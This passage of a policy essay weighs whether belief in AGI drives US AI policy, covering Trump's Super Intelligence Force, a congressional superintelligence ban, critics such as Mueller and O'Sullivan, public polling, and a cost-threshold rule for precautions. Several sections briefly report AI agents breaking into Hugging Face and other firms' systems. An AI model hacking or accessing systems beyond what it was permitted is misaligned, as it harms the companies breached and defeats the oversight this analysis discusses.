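Despite its title, the accord would make sense to someone who had never heard of superintelligence. Companies whose agents have broken into other firms need better controls, just as a leaking chemical plant does. Amodei had called for outside evaluators earlier in the month because he expects very powerful AI soon, so that belief may have influenced the accord through him. But the accord does not include his call for a slowdown.

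On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He has not said what powers it will have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, AI companies, religious organisations and others. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the government's personnel office, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The report is due around the beginning of February 2027. If the force uses it to request powers or money that make sense only if AGI is close, that would be better evidence of belief than anything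 Trump did in the autumn.

Trump was already building fast, avoiding binding rules and worrying about cyberattacks before he adopted the word, and he continued to do so under the new name in October. His orders of late 2025 promoted AI in science and attacked state rules. An order from June 2026 asked agencies to strengthen their defences against hackers, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also gave the government up to 30 days to look at powerful new models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

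### Proposals in Congress to ban superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban building or deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level department to write them. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would stop every leading company from training a new flagship model.

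Both versions of the bill are still in committee. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January, but Trump could veto anything they pass. Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year". Representative Ansari, who wants the same three measures, replied that Congress can't wait until 2027.

Sanders's ban on building superintelligence depends on a belief that it is possible more clearly than anything the White House has done, because the ban would make little sense, with its long prison sentence, if superintelligence could not be built. Sanders cites Hinton's 10–20% estimate of the risk of extinction as his reason. But he also calls for an end to "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs" and for a moratorium on data centres, which a sceptic could support just because of electricity bills. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks there is no risk of superintelligence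 and that the danger comes from "technofascists", could vote for the same moratorium for reasons unrelated to Sanders's fear of extinction.

Voters have mostly acted on ordinary grievances. Landes, using a count cited by Tom's Hardware, says about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so politicians would be wrong to read the results as a vote against superintelligence.

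The Sanders bill and Trump's order would also be hard to reconcile. If Congress accepted a definition of "Super Intelligence" that covered all AI and then banned superintelligence, the ban could make the government's own website illegal.

### Mueller on regulating a thing that doesn't exist

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet governance for decades, argued in the Journal of Cyber Policy that AGI is a myth that distorts how governments regulate digital technology. Like Pinker, he thinks people wrongly treat intelligence as one general power. In his view, they also imagine that a machine will develop its own goals, when it only pursues goals that people have given it, sometimes badly. He thinks they also assume that a very intelligent program would automatically have physical power, although it would still depend on electricity, chips and people to maintain them.

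The confusion affects policy, he argues, because a government that believes in AGI sees a single dangerous thing and looks for a way to control all of it. In an earlier article in Telecommunications Policy, he pointed out that AI runs on data, computing power, networks and software, so an authority that wanted to govern AI as such would have to supervise all four, which means supervising computing in general. He would rather governments regulate particular uses. Copyright law can deal with the text that companies copy to train their models, and the agency that approves medical devices can deal with software that reads scans.

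If Mueller is right, risk advocates' plans for licences and limits on computing are aimed at the wrong target, and so are boosters' plans to win a race to AGI. If AGI isn't a single thing a country can acquire, America can't win that race, and a policy built on winning will waste money by measuring success wrongly.

Mueller's proposal works best for harms that an existing regulator already covers. It's less clear which regulator should have dealt with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The case involved neither a medical device nor a copyright dispute, and OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. Mueller could answer that hacking is already a crime and that OpenAI should pay for the damage. That is fair after a break-in, but a government that wants to prevent the next one would still have to inspect models before anyone has decided what to use them for. It could do that without believing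 in AGI, so the choice between regulating uses and regulating models is partly separate from the argument over whether AGI is a myth.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Mueller, Stilgoe and many others think that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in a 2025 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, described its immediate harms such as bias, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a result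 afterwards.

Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's present harms. People were much more concerned about the present harms, whichever headlines they had read. This evidence suggests that public fear of extinction doesn't reduce concern about harms such as discrimination.

The sample is large and all three experiments had the same result, so the simple version of the distraction argument looks wrong. But the experiments measured what people say just after reading a few headlines, not after three years of them. Participants also answered before the events of 2026 made extinction a topic on the evening news.

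Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, who can worry about two things at once, so their result doesn't test the political version of the argument. That version concerns institutions that have to choose, such as a Senate committee with room for four hearings on AI, a newspaper with one technology reporter, or a foundation with a fixed budget. A better test would count hearings, bills and grants before and after extinction became a popular subject. California's legislature has passed laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, which suggests that it has room for both, but this is evidence from only one state.

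### Money, rivalry and break-ins

Three other explanations for American policy don't need anyone in government to believe in AGI, and they predict different things.

If commercial interest drives policy, we would expect governments to do what the companies want even when this contradicts the story about a race. The chip sale to China fits this prediction very well, as does the order against state laws, which spares companies the cost of complying with them. Commercial interest explains less about the accord, in which the companies accepted outside auditors, although they wrote the terms themselves and can't be sued over them.

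Rivalry with China predicts fast construction at home and strict limits on exports. It explains the tone of nearly everything that Clayton and Trump say, and American governments responded in much the same way to Chinese telephone networks, where superintelligence was not a concern. It doesn't explain the chip sale, although a president can care about both China and revenue and prioritize them differently at different times.

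If visible incidents drive policy, policies should follow soon after an incident and address what went wrong. The accord fits this pattern best. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of that month. In September, six companies signed the accord at the White House, promising that their models would "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Forecasts of catastrophe had circulated for more than ten years without producing such an agreement.

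These explanations account for most of what the Trump administration has done, and belief in AGI accounts for much less. But belief may also affect policy indirectly. Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started them because they expected AGI, and the two companies built the agents that broke into other firms' systems, raised the money that now pays for campaigns, and made the products that America wants to have before China does. An official who responds only to hackers, donors and Beijing is therefore still dealing with the results of other people's belief in AGI. Critics who say that this belief has shaped policy have a stronger case for its indirect influence than for the claim that presidents have come to share it. Persuading officials to stop believing in AGI would also change less than the critics hope, since the companies, their money and their agents would still be there.

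## Who gets to decide: inevitability, expertise and democratic consent

Nobody elected the people who run those companies. Maréchal calls their growing power a "coup from above", and many critics who use milder language agree that a few executives and their advisers are making a choice that belongs to everyone. This complaint could be right even if the forecasts are too, because correctly expecting to build AGI in 2028 doesn't give a company any more right to decide for the public.

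Critics argue that calling AGI inevitable takes the choice away from voters, that people who claim to know the future gain power they haven't earned, and that a democracy shouldn't base its laws on beliefs most citizens don't share.

### "Will happen" and "cannot be stopped"

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, argues at length against the inevitability claim. O’Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork and studies technology and culture, objects that executives talk about AGI as if it were a force of nature, when it depends on what people choose to fund and build. When they say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can’t stop us".

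He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Forecasters keep placing AGI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to have to answer for the forecast. People who treat "alignment" as the central problem have already assumed that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, young researchers follow the jobs, and governments delay regulation to protect their own companies. This leaves other kinds of AI research short of money and researchers, and helps make the prediction come true.

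Some of this is out of date, because several leading forecasters now name 2027 or 2028, which is soon enough that they could be held to account if they are wrong. Money also can't make an impossible machine work. Governments have funded fusion research for about seventy years without getting a commercial power station. But O'Sullivan is right that money affects which of several possible technologies people build.

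His argument is strongest against the claim that nobody can stop AGI, which is different from a forecast that it will arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the major governments will enforce a ban. She gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 without a ban and a 5% chance with one. Her overall forecast is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5%, or 72.5%. She expects AGI, but she also thinks a ban would almost certainly prevent it. If she tells a parliament only the 72.5%, its members may decide that voting for a ban is pointless, even though the figure is that high partly because she thinks a ban is unlikely.

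Benchmark scores are evidence about the 80% but not the 5%, which depends on other things, such as whether governments could find every large data centre and control the supply of chips. Advanced chips are fairly easy to control because most come from a few factories in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. But better software lets developers get the same results from fewer chips each year, so a ban would get harder to enforce. The closest precedent, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, has a mixed record. Nine countries have the weapons, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

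Amodei describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Its feasibility depends partly on what governments are prepared to do, and its desirability is a judgement on which voters may disagree with him. The belief that a pause can't work may also be self-fulfilling. If the American and Chinese governments would each accept a halt as long as the other did, but each is sure the other would cheat, neither will propose one.

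O'Sullivan's remedies don't depend on whether AGI arrives. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over things like facial recognition, proof of safety before companies release a system, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He says people can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how a neural network learns, just as they debate transport policy without knowing how engines work. That is true of choices about what a society wants. But whether a new model might break out of its test environment is a technical question, and voters need experts to help answer it, just as they need an engineer to tell them whether a bridge will stand up.

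Many risk advocates want the same safety tests and international limits, so O'Sullivan has less reason to quarrel with them than his essay suggests. He is more convincing about executives who warn of AGI while building it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Within days Altman had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left. The board's job was to put humanity before profit, and it lost to the staff and the main investor. That is a good reason not to rely on a company's own safeguards in place of law.

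### Prophets and experts

In *Conjuring the End*, a January 2025 essay for the law blog Opinio Juris, Elke Schwarz focuses on who gains from predictions of the end of the world. She uses "techno-eschatology" for visions of technology that include religious ideas of judgement and salvation. Christians traditionally believed that God had revealed how the world would end, while modern forecasters work it out with probabilities. In both cases, Schwarz argues, people who could credibly claim secret knowledge of humanity's future gained political power.

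She thinks investors understand this well. In his business book *Zero to One*, Thiel advised founders to build companies around secrets and called a great company "a conspiracy to change the world". In October 2024 his firm, Founders Fund, held an "Apocalypse Ball" and invited doomers and people who want to speed up technology.

But any forecaster whom people believe gains authority, including epidemiologists and central bankers. The main difference between an expert and a prophet is that other people can check the expert's work. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish their assumptions, and Pinker and Newport dispute claims like theirs in public. Schwarz's point about secrets applies much better to the AI companies, which have unreleased models and evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the findings that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Legislators can deal with this secrecy by giving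 independent inspectors access, whether or not anyone at the company talks like a prophet.

Like Gebru, Schwarz calls accelerationists and effective altruists two sides of the same coin. Her reason is that both have money in AI, but her argument applies better to Anthropic than to campaigners who want Anthropic to stop.

Thiel has brought prophecy into this debate more openly than anyone, though his prophecy is about the Antichrist and doesn't depend on superintelligence. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures about the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The Washington Post reviewed recordings of them, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Gizmodo reported that Thiel said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the 17th or 18th century, but today is "a Luddite who wants to stop all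 science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute he once funded. He called them and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason (2025).

In Thiel's account, the Antichrist takes power by promising to protect people from a catastrophe such as nuclear war, global warming or AI, and could be a world government instead of a person. Fortune (2026) describes an essay in which he borrows from the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose fictional Antichrist promises peace and wins people's affection before he rules them. Thiel hopes America will act as the "katechon", a biblical term for a force that holds the Antichrist back, but he admits that anything strong enough to do this could become the Antichrist itself. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere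 for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* points out that this makes America the natural candidate for both roles.

Without the theology, this is a reasonable worry. Governments do keep powers they took in an emergency. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophes, and Yudkowsky has written that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates an international agreement. Legislators can address the worry by giving a law an expiry date or by limiting inspections to the largest data centres. These measures can't answer the theological version, because if the Antichrist arrives with sensible promises of safety, a modest and popular rule is more suspicious than a harsh one. Thiel is then taking a choice out of ordinary politics, as O'Sullivan accuses AGI believers of doing, but he does it to prevent regulation.

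Thiel also makes a political argument. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical that AI "must be disarmed" and called for more international regulation. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June that this meant the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", because some Americans might listen to him and people in China probably wouldn't. The audience laughed. People can debate whether regulation would slow only one side without taking a view on the Book of Daniel.

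Thiel's lectures are weak evidence that making prophecies gives people power. He had co-founded PayPal and Palantir and helped launch Vance's career before he gave them, and people probably paid $200 a ticket because he was already rich and influential.

### Reasons that anyone can assess

Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, wrote the Canopy Forum paper that advises policymakers to treat apocalyptic beliefs about AI like the views of religious groups. He argues that effective altruism and rationalism are religions by a standard that American courts use. The standard comes from *Malnak v. Yogi* (1979), a case about teaching Transcendental Meditation in state schools. One judge proposed asking whether a belief system deals with ultimate questions, gives comprehensive answers, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy.

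May says AI believers deal with ultimate questions, such as the fate of humanity and whether the universe is a computer simulation. He finds a comprehensive system in their theories and a shared canon in books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He admits that the outward signs of religion are the hardest to find, but compares the effective altruists' pledge to give away 10% of their income to a Christian tithe. These similarities are poor reasons to discount a warning about AI. Someone can fear AI without believing that the universe is a simulation, and people who take the pledge often donate to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

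The legal label would also do less than May wants. If a court accepted it, the Constitution would protect AI believers from officials who treated them worse because of their faith. The label wouldn't make the believers' policies unlawful. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that a law doesn't establish a religion merely because it agrees with a religion's teachings.

May's better argument uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Laws bind everyone, so Rawls thought that they should rest on reasons that citizens of any faith, or none, can assess. "Shops must close on Sunday because God commands it" fails this standard. "Shops must close on Sunday so that workers get a day off with their families" meets it, even for someone who thinks it's a bad idea. Public reason concerns what sort of reason people give, so an argument can meet the standard and still be wrong. Some common arguments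 about AI compare like this:

| Argument | Who makes it | Can citizens of any faith assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have broken into companies, so developers need outside inspection | Risk advocates | Yes |
| AI may soon improve itself faster than people can control it | Risk advocates and some company leaders | Yes in principle, but companies hold back much of the evidence |
| Trillions of future digital lives matter more than present harms | Some longtermists | Only if they accept a disputed moral theory |
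| AI will cure diseases and make people richer | Boosters | Yes |
| Humanity is destined to merge with machines | Some boosters | No |
| Rules on AI prepare the way for the Antichrist | Thiel | No, but they can assess the fear of tyranny behind it |

The main arguments for caution therefore meet the standard, because they need only the premises that people want to live and that a machine might kill them. A bare p(doom) meets it less well, because if a witness tells a committee that the risk is 25% and can't explain how he got that number, the members can only decide whether they trust him.

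Rawls also allowed citizens to argue from their religion in public, provided that they or others could in due course give public reasons for the same policy. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, quoted the prophets and appealed to the Constitution. Some philosophers, such as Nicholas Wolterstorff, think even Rawls's condition is unfair to believers who can't separate their politics from their faith. On either view, the pope may campaign for AI regulation and Thiel may campaign against it. If a parliament refused to hear Yudkowsky because he sounds religious, it would be holding him to a stricter standard than either view sets for clergy.

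May doesn't propose this, and says AI believers "need to be welcome". He worries about experts who cite each other, run the conferences and staff both the universities and the companies. O'Sullivan shares this worry, and quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency, on how effective altruists could "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions". May also complains that a New York Times podcast introduced Kokotajlo as an "AI researcher" without mentioning his ties to effective altruism. By contrast, officials who took advice from Quakers during the Cold War knew their advisers were pacifists. A legislature shouldn't question witnesses about their creed, but it can ask who employs and funds them, and invite people from outside their circle.

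Many risk advocates reply that they are asking for democratic control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "we need AI legislation now", according to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). Amodei wants compulsory audits and Sanders wants a ban, and Congress would have to pass either. People who wanted to rule by prophecy would be unlikely to ask legislators to inspect them. Still, a new regulator could rely on the same few experts. Alexander's fallback plan, in which the more careful companies stay ahead, would also leave the most important decisions to private firms.

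Risk advocates can also use the argument about consent against the companies. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten, but only if the patient agrees to it. Hubinger thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone, and he works for a company that is building it. Whether or not his estimate is right, anyone who believes it and keeps building AI is risking the lives of eight billion other people without their permission.

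### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% wanted companies to stop work on powerful AI systems until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults that same week, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

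They also want somebody other than the companies to set the rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, and 9% were against. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and two-thirds said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The White House accord, by contrast, mostly leaves companies to police themselves.

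The wording of poll questions also affects who people say should regulate AI. Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the government should do more or companies should regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten chose the government, including 61% of Republicans. One Republican woman told the paper that "it's got to be dual". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that when a September poll of 2,051 adults asked about shared responsibility, most wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

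People don't have much faith in those who would regulate AI. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. But Quinnipiac found that even more people, 74%, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and someone who distrusts both the government and the companies may still want AI regulated.

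Many Americans worry that AI could cause human extinction, but how many depends on the question. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, which is close to the 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents who were very concerned. Far more people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

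CBS found that most people wanted to slow AI down but also to develop it faster than China does, which is possible only if China slows down too. When AP-NORC asked people to rate the government's priorities separately, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

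Polls run by advocacy groups warrant more caution because the sponsor chooses the options. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters in June preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but the independent pollsters found broadly similar results.

About one American in twenty agrees with the boosters who want companies to go faster, so if anyone in the industry is imposing their hopes or fears on the public, it is mostly the boosters. The charge is harder to make against risk advocates because their policies are popular, though many people seem to support those policies because they are afraid of hackers and unemployment. The autumn's warnings may have influenced the answers, since all of these polls except the AI Policy Institute's and possibly Fox's came after Coxon's resignation. But in Quinnipiac's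 September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

Polls like these are a weak form of consent, because respondents don't have to accept any trade-offs when they answer. Quinnipiac didn't ask its respondents how much slower growth they would accept, or how long they would wait for a new medicine. They were also all American, although an AI disaster would affect people in other countries too. And a risk advocate who appeals to the majority today would have to explain what should happen if, after a few good years, the majority wanted faster AI development.

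## Choosing policy while the belief remains disputed

Legislators can't wait for forecasters to agree, because doing nothing about AI is also a policy and could be the wrong one. A town council deciding whether to build a flood wall has a smaller version of this problem. Nobody knows whether the river will flood, but the council can weigh the price of the wall against the chance of a flood and the damage the wall would prevent.

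For AI, there are roughly three policies to choose from and two possible futures, one in which AI that can do most intellectual work arrives within a few years and one in which it doesn't. Each cell gives the main loss from that policy in that future.

| Policy | If advanced AI arrives soon | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | People may lose control of systems that nobody tested properly, or a few owners may gain power over everyone else | Investors and the public lose money on data centres, and governments have neglected other problems |
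| Take precautions | Cures and other benefits come later, and a less careful country may get ahead | Companies pay for checks they didn't need, and useful products come later |
| Treat AI as an ordinary technology | Laws and defences come too late for dangers that no existing regulator covers | Fraud, bias and similar harms continue until regulators catch up |

No policy is best both if advanced AI is coming soon and if it isn't. If it isn't, treating AI as an ordinary technology probably does the least harm. If it is, boosters and risk advocates disagree about which loss would be largest. Boosters are most concerned about the people who would die waiting for a cure if AI were delayed, while risk advocates are most concerned about the people who would die if a company lost control of its AI systems.

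### The threshold rule

Call the loss from an AI catastrophe L, and the probability that it happens without the precaution p. The precaution costs c, whatever happens, and removes a fraction r of the danger. Without it, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is c + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is worth taking when it makes the total smaller, which happens when

p > c / (r × L)

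If c is 0.5, L is 100 and r is 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.1 × 100), or 5%. The units don't matter as long as c and L share them. If 100 stands for everything a country has, this precaution costs 0.5% of that and removes only a tenth of the danger, yet it's worth taking once the probability reaches 5%.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If the same precaution removed only 1% of the danger, the threshold would be 50%. If it instead cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.5%. Someone with a low p(doom) can therefore support a cheap precaution, and someone with a high p(doom) can reject an expensive one that hardly works. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter suggested first deciding, at least roughly, what p(doom) would change a decision. That would avoid a lot of arguing, because if the threshold is 1%, the decision is the same whether the risk is 8% or 12%.

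The p in this rule is the probability of a catastrophe, not of AGI. Someone who sees a 40% chance of AGI soon, and a 15% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, has a p of 6%. Someone who accepts the 15% figure but sees only a 10% chance of AGI soon has a p of 1.5%.

People can also expect the technology to arrive soon without fearing extinction. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews the podcaster Prakash Narayanan, who expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". He thinks competition will stop any one AI from taking over, because somebody has to pay for every data centre. If the probability is zero, no spending on precautions against extinction is justified. But no evidence could ever raise a probability of exactly zero, so the figure is hard to defend for a technology he expects to produce far crazier incidents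 than the attack on Hugging Face.

### How soft the numbers are

Estimates of p vary enormously. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will end normal life for his readers within a year, whether through death, enslavement or being caught up in a war. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports much lower estimates from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. Those forecasts put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These estimates cover different events and periods, so averaging them would be a mistake.

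Pinker reportedly dismisses Alexander's estimate as "moods with decimal points". The phrase comes from Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, so it may not be Pinker's exact wording. But it fits his 2023 complaint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

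Predictions that depend on a long chain of events are fragile, as Pinker suggests. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the probability of all five is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it's about 3%. Reasonable people could easily disagree that much about each step, and the two results fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. People worried about the risk can reply that there may be several routes to disaster, which would raise the total probability.

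In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case against using these numbers. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. But nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, and the proposed substitutes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't show whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroids because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess. They think p(doom) mainly serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification",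 though they don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead.

They object only to using these forecasts in public policy. Companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts helpful, and Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. But a government has to justify its decisions to those they harm, such as a firm that relies on a freely available model the government wants to restrict.

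Harford notes that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation, as well as to decide what to do. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hardly considered whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a committee could agree on a p(doom) of 10% and still not know whether to spend its money on computer security, defences against new diseases or a treaty.

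A government that rejects the number still has to choose, though. If it refuses a cheap and effective precaution because nobody knows the risk, it is acting as if the risk were below the threshold. Alexander called this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy" when the economist Tyler Cowen seemed to argue that deep uncertainty about AI was a reason for less alarm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen* observed that real uncertainty would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

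Applying the rule also doesn't require an exact p. If credible estimates run from 0.5% to 20%, a precaution with a threshold of 0.1% is justified under all of them, and one with a threshold of 50% under none. The choice depends on which estimate is right only for precautions with thresholds between 0.5% and 20%. For many of those, r may be less well supported than p. Hundreds of researchers have published a p(doom), but hardly anyone has estimated how much of the danger an audit would remove.

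### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The rule gives absurd results when L is large enough. If the loss includes a billion times as many future people, L in the example goes from 100 to 100 billion, and the threshold drops to one in 20 billion. Nobody can show that a proposed disaster is less likely than that, so the rule would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imagined end of the world.

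Müller and Spielkamp make this their main complaint about longtermism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. They also object to the calculation itself, because they think no benefit elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights.

A government can avoid the problem by counting only people who are alive now, or by ignoring dangers for which nobody can describe a plausible cause. If it acted on a one-in-20-billion danger, it would also have to consider the equally remote chance that the precaution itself dooms everyone, and nobody can estimate either chance. It could protect rights by first ruling out policies that violate them, such as spying on every computer user, and then applying the rule to the rest. These limits don't weaken most risk advocates' case, because a 10% chance that everyone alive will die isn't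 tiny, but the advocates do have to defend that estimate.

### Precautions that concentrate power

Precautions can also create dangers. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail and could concentrate power in a few hands. He would rather let everyone have the most powerful models, so that society as a whole can study the harms and counter them.

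The rule can account for this. If a precaution has a 1% chance of giving somebody oppressive power, and that would be half as bad as the catastrophe, its cost rises by 1% of 50, or 0.5. In the original example, this doubles the threshold from 5% to 10%. But the danger of concentrated power also counts against leaving AI companies alone. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy who is relatively unworried about extinction. Casper wants a pause, taxes and regulation because he fears that a handful of companies will have extremely powerful AI and everyone else will become helpless. He also opposes research that most risk advocates consider essential, on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals.

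Howard and Casper share the same fear but want nearly opposite policies. As with regulatory capture, much depends on whether the rules spare smaller developers.

### Resilience and rights

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting those products adopted across the economy. A laboratory may invent things quickly, but hospitals and power stations have to test new tools, change their procedures and retrain their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, which would give governments time to respond.

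They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm of any kind. If criminals can use AI to find flaws in software, for example, the government should help software maintainers find and fix those flaws first. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful models to a few approved developers. These restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and a mistake by one approved company harms everyone who depends on it.

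Much of this, including better computer security and monitoring for new diseases, would be worth doing even if AI never improved again. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is more doubtful. Anthropic's sales grew about thirteenfold in a year, which is quick even for software, although a company can buy a tool long before it reorganises its work around it. Resilience also fails against extinction, the outcome that risk advocates fear most, because nobody could recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late".

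AlgorithmWatch, which works in Germany and Switzerland, also wants to begin with existing systems, but it stresses rights more than resilience. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but like O'Sullivan they criticise both boosters and risk advocates for treating superintelligence as destiny. The organisation develops tools for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, and it investigates particular harms. For instance, it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates in Germany.

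Müller and Spielkamp also describe a slower route to catastrophe. Human rights violations weaken democracies, and weak democracies can't cooperate, so they can't deal with a threat to everyone. Müller and Spielkamp find this about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admit it would take research to show whether longtermists really neglect such risks. They are less convincing when they say that longtermist worries conveniently don't threaten current business models. A pause on training new models would threaten Anthropic's business far more than an impact assessment would. They also promise "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" without saying what these would be.

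Risk advocates reply that some defences take years to build. Müller and Spielkamp quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". If inspectors need three years to develop ways to check what happens inside a foreign data centre, a government that begins only when superintelligence is a year away will be two years late. This is a good argument for starting the research now, which costs little and leaves the decision open, but a weaker one for halting development now, which costs far more and, if the sceptics are right, achieves much less.

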